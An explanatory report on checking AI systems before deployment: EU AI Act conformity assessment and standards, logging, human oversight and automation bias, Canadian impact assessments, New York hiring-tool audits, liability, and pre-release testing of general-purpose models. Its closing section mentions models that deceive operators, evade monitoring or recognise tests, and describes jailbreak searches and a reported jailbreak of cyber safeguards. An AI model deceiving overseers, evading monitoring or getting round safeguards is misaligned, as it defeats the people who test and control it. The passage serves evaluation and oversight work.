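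A company that sells a regulated product containing AI follows the assessment procedure that product law already requires, with Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act added. To sell a mammogram reader in Europe, for example, a company already needs a notified body to assess it under medical device law, and that body would examine the AI requirements at the same time. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarifies that the assessment also covers the quality management system. A product that falls under both a product law and Annex III follows the product law's procedure.

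Some product laws let makers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The Act keeps this option only for makers who also apply harmonised standards, or official substitutes called common specifications, that cover all of Articles 9 to 15. Until those exist, the maker of a toy containing high-risk AI can't use the option, even if the toy meets every conventional toy standard.

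The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a role in a few cases. For example, if a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment. The Commission will then pass the work to a notified body, which the company still pays directly.

### Requirements without a failure rate

Articles 9 to 15 serve all three regulatory goals, and each leaves the company something to decide:

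| Article | What it requires | Main goal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management and testing | Safety | Which remaining risks are acceptable |
| 10 | Suitable data, checked for bias | Reliability | How representative the data must be |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Accountability | Little, since Annex IV lists the contents |
| 12 | Automatic logging | Accountability | Which events to log, for most systems |
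| 13 | Clear information for the organisation using the system | Accountability | How much explanation is enough |
| 14 | Human oversight | Safety | How closely people must watch |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reliability | What level is appropriate |

The goals overlap more than the table shows. For instance, biased data can make recruitment software less reliable for one group of applicants, and weak cybersecurity can make a medical device dangerous.

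None of the seven articles sets a maximum failure rate. Article 9 requires companies to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but the company chooses both. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the company must state in the instructions. One CV-ranking product might overlook 5% of well-qualified applicants and another 20%, and both could conform if their makers had set suitable targets in advance and could defend them.

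A single maximum error rate would not have worked for the EU AI Act, because the Act covers such a wide range of systems. One error in a thousand would be excellent for CV-ranking software but alarming for a system that stops lift doors closing on people. Someone still has to set a limit for each kind of system, and Levy and Perl would give that job to a public authority.

### How harmonised standards fill the gap

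The EU has long set broad requirements in law and left the technical details to standards organisations. For the AI Act, the Commission gave this task to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission made the request in May 2023 and amended it in January 2025. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data, accuracy, robustness, human oversight and quality management.

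Once CEN and CENELEC have finished a standard, the Commission can cite it in the Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can rebut this *presumption of conformity* by showing that the system breaks the law, but the company does not have to prove its case from scratch. Using a standard is voluntary. A company that chooses its own methods must explain in its technical documentation how they meet the requirements.

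The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. If a standard covers accuracy but not cybersecurity, a company that follows it is not presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements.

The first finished standard, EN 18286, sets out how an organisation that provides AI systems should run its quality management system, and does not cover the AI systems themselves. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Smith describes the standard as designed to cover Article 17. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

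EN 18286, which covers a company's procedures, was apparently still the only harmonised standard under the Act in early December 2026. A recruitment software company that follows it can therefore be presumed to have sound procedures, but not to have software that is accurate, robust or built on suitable data.

Further standards may not set the error rates that the Act leaves open. Like the Act, a standard that applies to every high-risk system cannot set one error rate for all of them. It can specify how to choose a measure of accuracy, collect test data and report uncertainty, which would make companies' claims easier to compare. The limit on how many qualified applicants hiring software may overlook would still have to come from a narrower standard for recruitment or from the company.

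Standards can settle questions that the legislators left open, so it matters who writes them. Consumer and worker groups have some say. Smith counts 17 partner or liaison organisations that can comment on drafts, including the European Trade Union Confederation and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer group ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But the right to comment does not include a vote, and outsiders find it hard to tell how the drafters dealt with the comments.

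On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can recommend changes but can't impose them. Most of the standards were still unfinished when she made the request, so the Commission has time to act on it.

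### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify a system

Many companies already advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a December 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To earn it, a company must show an outside auditor that it has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects its mistakes. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, point out that this is a management standard, not a technical specification for individual systems, and that certification does not amount to compliance with the Act.

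A company with such a certificate could sell one CV-ranking product that works well and another that marks down anyone with a gap in employment. The auditor would have confirmed that the company has a process for finding such faults, but not that the company had used it to find this one. Good procedures make good products more likely, but Povyakalo and Strigini's warning about inferring a low failure rate from good practice also applies here.

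The certificate also gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, not even with Article 17, because the Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 in the Official Journal. A company may reuse much of the work it did for the certificate when it applies EN 18286, but it would still have to assess each high-risk system separately.

### A trial self-certification

Autischer and colleagues tried self-assessment on software that guesses people's emotions from their faces. The software came from RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam films the viewer and the story on the screen changes with the viewer's expression. They had already assessed the original software and found several shortcomings, but could not fix them because it was no longer in development. This time they rebuilt it, improved it and assessed the result.

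Autischer and colleagues used the AI Assessment Catalogue, a long questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It has six headings: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor collects evidence for each question and then argues that the system meets the criterion. Autischer and colleagues covered only reliability and fairness. They left out other headings with the same medium level of risk because they ran out of time.

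The rebuilt original model sorted faces into four emotions (anger, fear, calm and surprise) and was right about 54% of the time. The software's documentation gave accuracy figures but no measure of confidence. The team's tests found that the model's confidence in its answers was about 27%, where 25% would mean no preference among the four emotions. They also measured entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly. The model scored 1.38, and the maximum for four options is ln 4, or about 1.386. The model therefore had almost no preference among the four emotions for nearly every face, which readers could not have learned from the accuracy figures alone.

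The team then built a larger network, added a third collection of photographs, and simulated poor lighting, blur and head coverings. They also labelled the photographs by race, gender and age so they could check whether the software worked equally well for different groups. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the team's minimum of 60%, and confidence rose to 79%.

Part of the gain in accuracy may reflect easier pictures, because the two figures come from different sets of photographs. The new model's higher confidence also doesn't show that it is more reliable. If the 79% is an average over all the test photographs, the model is overconfident by about 11 percentage points, since it was right only 68% of the time. An operator who trusted its confidence would expect 21 mistakes in every 100 faces, but the model would make 32.

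The fairness results show how much depends on the assessor's judgement. Accuracy was nearly 70% for white faces, 67% for Asian faces and 62% for African-American faces, and the team considered these gaps acceptable. Accuracy was only 46% for people aged 70 and over. The team still passed the software because it could not find more photographs of older people, who were not the installation's main audience, but added that anyone using it elsewhere would need to fix the problem first. The low accuracy for this group would have little effect on an overall accuracy figure. If the group made up 2% of the photographs, raising its accuracy to the average would add less than half a percentage point.

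Autischer and colleagues concluded that the catalogue was valuable during development because its questions helped them find and correct faults. They also concluded that passing it did not show compliance with the Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and the team was assessing its own work. They also did not set up the quality management system or the monitoring that the Act requires.

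Emotion recognition is one of the biometric uses for which a company may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. No harmonised standards exist yet for Articles 9 to 15, so a company selling emotion recognition software under the Act's high-risk rules would currently need a notified body to assess it.

### The 2026 postponement

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. By late 2025, preparations were well behind schedule. After consultations, the European Commission reported delays in designating national authorities and assessment bodies, and a lack of harmonised standards. The European Parliament voted for a delay on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on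 artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered directly by the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists technical standards as one of the main reasons for the extension. Companies that wanted to comply on time would have had to guess what the standards would require, and some would have had to redo the work. Because of the delay, job applicants will go another 16 months without any of the protection the rules were meant to give them.

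Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt from conformity assessment unless their design changes significantly. For example, a company that sells a CV-ranking product before 2 December 2027 can keep selling it afterwards without an assessment. Selling one unit in time exempts later units of the same type, which gives companies a reason to launch early. However, providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system never changes.

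It is unclear whether there will be enough notified bodies. The amending regulation gives no figure for how many bodies member states have designated under the Act, but it cites slow progress in setting up national assessment frameworks as a reason for the delay. It also includes several measures to speed up the process. For example, a body that already assesses medical devices or lifts can reuse some of its paperwork and, where the product law provides for it, submit a single application.

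In the meantime, bodies designated under a product law may assess AI in those products if authorities have already checked their independence and competence against some of the AI Act's conditions. They must apply for designation under the Act itself by 28 January 2028. The requirements for AI in these products take effect about six months later, so a slow decision on an application could leave a body's status uncertain when manufacturers need its assessments.

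The total number of notified bodies is a poor guide to how many can assess a given product, because the regulation introduces codes for what each body is competent to assess. Eleven codes correspond to product laws, three to kinds of biometric system, and eight to types of AI technology. A body that wants to assess software for reading X-rays would need the code for medical devices and the one for AI that processes images. If the software used a generative model, the body would need a different technology code. AI agents come under a code for "emerging" technologies, in which few assessors are likely to have much experience.

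### The case for self-assessment

The Act's preamble defends self-assessment mainly on practical grounds. Professional certifiers know product safety but have little experience of the risks in recruitment or credit scoring. The legislators therefore limited outside assessment of Annex III systems to biometrics, "at least in an initial phase". If every recruitment product needed assessment by a notified body, the few qualified assessors would have long queues, and less qualified ones might take on work they did not understand.

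Assessment is also harder for small companies to afford, because a start-up with one product and three clients can't spread the cost over thousands of customers as a large software company can. If outside assessment drove small companies out of the market, employers would have fewer products to choose from, and the remaining ones would not necessarily be safer.

The maker also knows the system best. Autischer and colleagues discovered the emotion software's low confidence by rebuilding and testing the software, after the documents alone had not revealed it. An outside assessor who spent a few days with the same documents might well have missed it. Notified bodies can demand further tests, but they must suspect a problem before they know which test to demand.

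### The case for independent assessment

The maker's knowledge is useful only if the maker wants to find faults. A company that has spent two years on a product and promised it to customers has strong reasons to judge a remaining risk acceptable. The art installation's assessors had little money at stake and reported the poor result for older people. A company selling the same software to shops might not have looked for that result, or might have chosen age groups that hid it.

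Self-assessment is weakest where the people affected can't see the errors. A job applicant whom recruitment software wrongly rejects may never find out, whereas a building's owner will soon hear about a lift that traps someone. Authorities that depend on complaints will hear little about systems like recruitment software, so the case for checking them before sale is stronger. Yet the Act doesn't require a notified body to assess recruitment software, though lifts often need one.

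Outside assessment has failed before. The French company PIP made breast implants from industrial silicone until inspectors found out in 2010. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the company's quality system and audited it repeatedly without discovering the substitution. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem. The EU has since tightened the rules for medical devices, but the case shows why a notified body that reads an AI company's documents without testing the software may add little protection.

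As with reviewers of safety cases, the manufacturer usually chooses and pays the notified body, and may prefer one known for being quick and undemanding. Public authorities supervise notified bodies to limit the effect of this incentive, but the supervisors also need to understand AI.

Random inspections after sale could give companies a reason to assess themselves honestly, at much lower cost than assessing every system. Their effect depends on the penalties. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. The 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to somewhat bigger companies. A company with a turnover of 10 million euros would therefore risk a fine of at most 300,000 euros. If authorities inspected one system in twenty each year, its expected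 fine would be at most 15,000 euros a year, which could easily be less than the cost of testing a product properly. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw the product, which would hurt it more.

The Act allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses without new legislation. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The Commission will have little evidence about self-assessment until the rules have applied for a year or two. By then it should also know whether there are enough assessors. A possible shortage is the strongest practical objection to requiring outside assessment for recruitment software now.

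## Checking accountability before a system is used

An employer can test recruitment software on a thousand old applications before buying it, but this won't show whether a wrongly rejected applicant will get an answer, because accountability applies only after something has happened. A regulator who wants to check accountability in advance has to look for what a later investigation would need: a party that must answer for the system, records of what the system did, a person who can step in, and a published assessment of whom the system could harm. A company can provide each of these in a form that looks complete but is useless in practice.

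| What should be in place | What a regulator can inspect | What a purely formal version looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A named responsible party | Contracts, accounts, insurance, and who has the power to halt the system | A subsidiary with no money, or a manager who can't delay a launch |
| Records | A trial reconstruction of one decision | Gigabytes of server logs that omit what the model received |
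| A human able to intervene | Training, time per case, and how many planted errors reviewers catch | A recruiter who confirms 400 rejections an hour |
| A published impact assessment | The document, whom its writers consulted, and what they changed as a result | A questionnaire that staff fill in after the purchase |

### A party that can answer

Before authorising a vehicle under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must be satisfied that the company answerable for its driving, the *authorised self-driving entity*, has a good reputation, is financially sound and can meet its obligations. Officials can check much of this from accounts and court records. Once the authorisation scheme is in force, they will be able to fine the company or withdraw the authorisation if its vehicles break traffic rules.

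Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies build and use a system. New York City's law on hiring software puts all its duties on employers, partly because the city has no power over software companies based elsewhere. But most employers lease the software and can't see how it works, so they may be unable to explain why they rejected an applicant. The EU AI Act leaves a similar gap. According to Punzi and colleagues, the developer of a general-purpose model gives its full technical documentation only to the authorities, and the companies that build on the model get a shorter version.

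### Reconstructing a rejected application

Suppose an accountant is rejected for a job on 5 March and complains in August that the software misread her CV. The software had converted the CV to plain text, and a language model had scored the text against the job description. Anyone scoring below 65 went on a list of rejections for a recruiter to confirm. Her logged score was 61.

With complete records, an investigator can rerun the decision. He gives the stored text to the same version of the model with the same instructions, and does this twenty times because language models can vary from run to run. The scores fall between 59 and 63, so the original 61 was typical. He then compares the text with the CV and finds that the CV's two-column layout made the converter drop a job the applicant held from 2019 to 2023. When he restores the job, the same model gives her 74. The conversion error caused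 the rejection, and the software company can now check other applicants who sent two-column CVs.

A single missing record can spoil this investigation:

| Missing record | What the investigator can still find | What he can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| The text the model received | The current converter reads the CV correctly, and she scores 74 | Whether the converter or the model caused the 61 |
| The model version | The current model gives the faulty text 70, which is a pass | Whether the missing job made any difference to the old model |
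| The original CV | The stored text scores 61 again | Whether the text was accurate |
| The recruiter's actions | Why she scored 61 | Whether anybody looked at her application |

The third case is the most misleading, because the software appears to have worked perfectly. Asking the model in August why it gave her 61 in March wouldn't help much, because it would generate a new explanation, which might be plausible but wrong.

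*Pramana* (2026) points out that auditors of an opaque hiring tool have to rebuild each candidate's score from logs in this way. It proposes a protocol that would instead have the system record each claim it makes about a candidate and the source for that claim. Keeping old model versions available is a simpler precaution, but an outside supplier may retire them. Punzi and colleagues say that changes to a supplier's model, among other events, can make scores inconsistent, and suggest version control as evidence that a company has dealt with the risk.

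The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For CV software, the Act requires only that the logs be suitable for purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system. A company might try to meet that requirement by logging only times and scores.

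The software company and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The accountant's log could therefore be deleted on 5 September, a few weeks after her complaint. Other laws may require longer storage, but data protection law gives companies a reason to delete old CVs. The Act also entitles people to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, but an employer that kept only the score could explain little about that role.

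A regulator could test all of this before launch by submitting a made-up application, then asking the company to update its model and reconstruct the original decision. The test would take an afternoon, and the regulator would learn more from it than from a written logging policy.

### Whether a human would catch the mistake

Under the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In Canada, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, a human must make the final decision when a federal system is in one of the two highest impact levels.

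These rules depend on people noticing when the software is wrong, and often they don't. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, or to overlook a problem because the computer did not flag it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated the second kind in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not flag a problem, students using it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid.

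Professionals make similar mistakes. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

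The AI Act requires companies to make overseers aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, and research suggests that other conditions are more useful, such as access to independent information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had the caller's account and other records to judge by, and they could overrule the software.

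Another condition is that the person does the task well. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. As AI improves, a human reviewer may therefore make decisions less accurate on average. There can still be other good reasons to have one, such as handling unusual cases or explaining the outcome to the person affected.

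How carefully reviewers check a system also depends on what they have to answer for. In a follow-up experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias among participants who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A recruiter whose manager counts only how many applications she clears has an incentive to accept the system's recommendations without checking them.

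The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, can't by itself show that oversight works, although companies sometimes offer it as evidence. A rate of 1% could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading its recommendations. A better test is to plant known errors without telling the reviewer which day the test takes place. If a company slips 50 wrong rejections into the recruiter's queue and she catches 20, her detection rate is 40%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 55%, but even at 55% she would miss too many errors to be the main safeguard.

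Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm by making a faulty tool look acceptable and shifting the blame to the person using it. Green proposes that public agencies show that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system. The AI Act comes close to this by requiring developers to design for effective oversight, but, as with accuracy, it sets no minimum standard.

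### Impact assessments in Europe and Canada

The AI Act assigns the *fundamental rights impact assessment* to the organisation that uses a system, which knows more than the developer about the people affected. Before first use, the organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong. It then sends the results to a national authority, which does not have to approve them.

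The duty to assess a system's effect on people's rights covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer does not have to assess its CV software in this way. The duty does not apply to any of these uses before December 2027, so there is no compliance record yet.

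Canada's is much longer. Its Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before an automated decision system goes into use. The scoring, described on the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, works as follows:

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, such as whether a decision is reversible, for a maximum of 169 points.
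2. It answers 41 questions about safeguards, for a maximum of 77 points.
3. If it has at least 80% of the safeguard points, it deducts 15% from its risk score.
4. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II to 50% and Level III to 75%, with Level IV above that.

One point on the safeguards questionnaire can determine whether a human has to make the final decision, which is required at Level III but not at Level II. A system with 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. If the department has 62 safeguard points, it can deduct 15% from the risk score. That lowers the score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. With 61 safeguard points, the department gets no deduction and the system stays in Level III.

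A worse flaw is the instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when the answer to a question is unknown. If the department in this example did not know the answers to risk questions that would have added 8 points, its score would fall to 82 (49%) and it would be rated Level II without any credit for safeguards. A department that buys software from a secretive supplier may therefore get a lower score than one that knows its system well. Reviewers can ask for documents to support other answers, but a department can answer "unknown" without any. If unknown answers received the highest score, departments would have a reason to find the answers.

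A low risk score, even if honestly assigned, can leave a gap in accountability. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one employment insurance tool give it 30 risk points and place it in Level I. The tool finds claims for which a recalculation would change nothing, so that officers can set them aside. Level I requires neither peer review nor public notice. Officers will recalculate a claim if the client asks about it, but a client who doesn't know that software set the claim aside has little reason to ask.

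Departments were slow to publish assessments. An early report, The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust*, found that only two tools had been through the process. By 2024 the total was 18, according to The Conversation's *The federal government’s proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of the published assessments were for systems used by the immigration department. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa notes that the assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal, but only some are.

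Nobody outside the government can calculate a compliance rate from these numbers. In November 2025 Canada published a register of federal AI systems, which *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed in full. The register listed 409 systems at 42 of the government's more than 200 institutions. But departments use 86% of the systems internally, about 44% were still in development, and many have no part in decisions about individuals, so most may not need an assessment. Existing systems also had extra time to comply, until 24 June 2026 according to *SCITUS* (2026).

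The register does little to fill the gap. Das and colleagues found that it describes what the software can do but rarely how officials learn to use it or when they may depart from its advice. About a quarter of the entries do not specify the system's data. Das and colleagues warn of a "performative compliance exercise", in which people can see that a system exists but have no better means of challenging it. Their evidence comes from the register alone, so departments may have better procedures than it shows, but a person with a complaint would still have trouble finding them.

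### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share for the most-selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the law, though it may be breaking others.

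*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that, in the law's first months, 155 student investigators looked for evidence that 391 employers were complying. They found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%).

These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets one of these conditions, so two companies with identical software can have different duties. When an audit is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has concluded that its tool is exempt. The study calls this "null compliance".

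Employers also have a reason to keep an unfavourable audit private. The fine for each violation is at most 1,500 dollars a day, or 547,500 dollars a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers as suspecting that lawyers may advise clients that breaking the law is less risky than publishing evidence against themselves. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, which could mean that the tools are fair or that employers with worse results did not publish them.

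Published audits can also miss bias. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for audits up to November 2024 and found 116, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the old results were gone.

Missing data was a frequent problem, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants leave out their sex. Among the rest, 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women advance, so the ratio for women is 0.9. If the other 200 were half men and half women, and 50 of those men but only 10 of those women advanced, the true ratio would be 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratios for many of the audited tools could fall below 0.8 after allowing for missing data.

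For tools that score applicants, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is 1.0. But the ten highest scorers could still all be men, and an employer that interviews only the top ten would then interview no women. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

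The city did little to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The responsible city department had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the department. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that few people had complained and that the department had not checked why.

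The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a new commissioner with more staff, a new research division and an interest in decisions made by algorithms. But City & State (2026) reported in August that the city still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use.

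Other states have been reluctant to copy the audits. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about the tool and the data it uses, but doesn't require an audit. Cunningham and Witt note that legislators also dropped a requirement to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, so the accountant would learn that software had assessed her, but not that it had lost four years of her career.

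### Whether liability could do the job instead

If companies had to pay for all the harm their AI systems caused, regulators might not need to check those systems beforehand. Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out when this holds. Liability works well when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, which is usually true of AI. It also costs little when nothing goes wrong, because courts deal only with actual harm, whereas regulators have to examine harmless products too. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to keep useful logs and train its reviewers without anyone telling it how.

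Shavell also identified two conditions under which liability fails: when the company can't afford to pay, and when it is likely to escape a lawsuit. Suppose a precaution costs 300,000 euros a year and cuts the annual chance of a 10-million-euro accident from 10% to 5%. It prevents 500,000 euros of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But a company with only 2 million euros can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it just 100,000. If only half of all victims win their claims, the saving drops to 50,000. In both cases the company saves money by skipping the precaution.

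Compulsory insurance or a check on a company's finances can deal with the first problem, and British law uses both for self-driving vehicles. The vehicle's insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so an injured pedestrian does not have to prove what went wrong in the software.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses the second problem. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. Breaching the AI Act's advance requirements can therefore make later claims easier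 to win, which gives companies a reason to comply.

The directive would not help the accountant, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or lost earnings on their own. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability that could have helped victims of discrimination, but abandoned it in 2025.

In the United States, a House Democrat released draft legislation in October 2026 that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Easier lawsuits would help most in cases like a vehicle accident, where the victim knows about the harm and can guess its source. They would help less in hiring, where victims are less likely to know that they were harmed or by what. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle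 a federal claim that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The case came to light because one rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and was offered an interview. Most applicants would not think to try this. A New York bias audit would not have been designed to find the problem either, because it covers only sex, race and ethnicity.

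Passing a check before deployment can also reduce a manufacturer's liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that FDA premarket approval of a medical device blocks many injury claims under state law. Most AI devices are instead cleared through the less demanding 510(k) route, which generally does not block such claims, so patients harmed by these devices can still sue. If legislators gave similar protection to AI systems that had passed only a review of their documentation, victims would lose the right to sue with little assurance that the systems had been safe to use.

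## Testing general-purpose AI models before release

Recruitment software has one task, so an assessor can test it with a made-up application. A *general-purpose AI model*, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, has no fixed task. One customer may use it to plan school lessons, another to run a payroll, and a third to look for flaws in a bank's software. The developer can't define an operational domain for it because nobody can list the conditions in which people will use it or estimate how common each will be. Without an operational domain, no set of test questions yields a failure rate that applies to real use.

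Testers therefore concentrate on a few outcomes that would be disastrous in almost any setting:

| Kind of test | What testers want to know | How they find out | How a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Could the model help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network? | Set tasks, with the model's refusals switched off | The testers did not get the best out of the model |
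| Behaviour | Does the model deceive its operators or evade their monitoring? | Staged scenarios | The model recognises the scenario as a test |
| Safeguards | Can a determined user get round the refusals and filters? | Attacks by specialists | An outsider later finds an attack that the specialists missed |

If a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, its filters hardly matter for that risk. Once it can help, the developer has to argue either that the model won't or that something will stop it, and tests support those two arguments less well than they support a claim that the model lacks the ability. All three kinds of test mainly concern safety, so a model could pass them all and still be unreliable at ordinary work, such as by getting a third of its payroll calculations wrong.

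### One evaluation, from access to report

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a new model could break into a small company's network without human help. The institute and the developer first agree on access, and the developer gives the testers three weeks. The testers need a version without refusals or filters, because the public version refuses most requests to carry out attacks. It also helps them to see the model's written reasoning.

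Before running the model, the testers decide what result would worry them. They build a copy of a small company's network and define success as reaching the payroll database. Then they try to get the best performance they can from the model, which is called *elicitation*. With a two-hour limit, the model fails in all 20 attempts. With a full day and better software tools, it succeeds in 2 of 20. If the testers had stopped after the first round, they would have reported that the model lacked the ability.

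A 10% success rate would be far too low for a payroll assistant, but it is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent and nobody notices the failed ones, 30 attempts give the attacker a 96% chance of getting in at least once. Even 20 failures out of 20 would not have ruled out a 10% success rate, because the zero-failure bound still allows a rate of about 14% per attempt. To show that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 would succeed, the testers would need about 3,000 day-long attempts without a success. Running many copies at once makes that feasible, though expensive.

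The testers then search the finished product for a *jailbreak*, a technique that gets a model to do what it should refuse, and record how long the search takes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found jailbreaks for every system it tested. But the expert time needed to get help with biological misuse had risen from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. Time is a sensible measure because testers can't prove that no jailbreak exists, but once a specialist has found one, other people may be able to copy it in a minute.

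How much a jailbreak matters also depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reportedly got Anthropic's Fable 5 model to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic replied that other released models could already do the same, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The comparison is fair for one model, but repeating it over many releases allows each model to be slightly more dangerous than the last, the same drift that can occur in a chain of 510(k) predicates.

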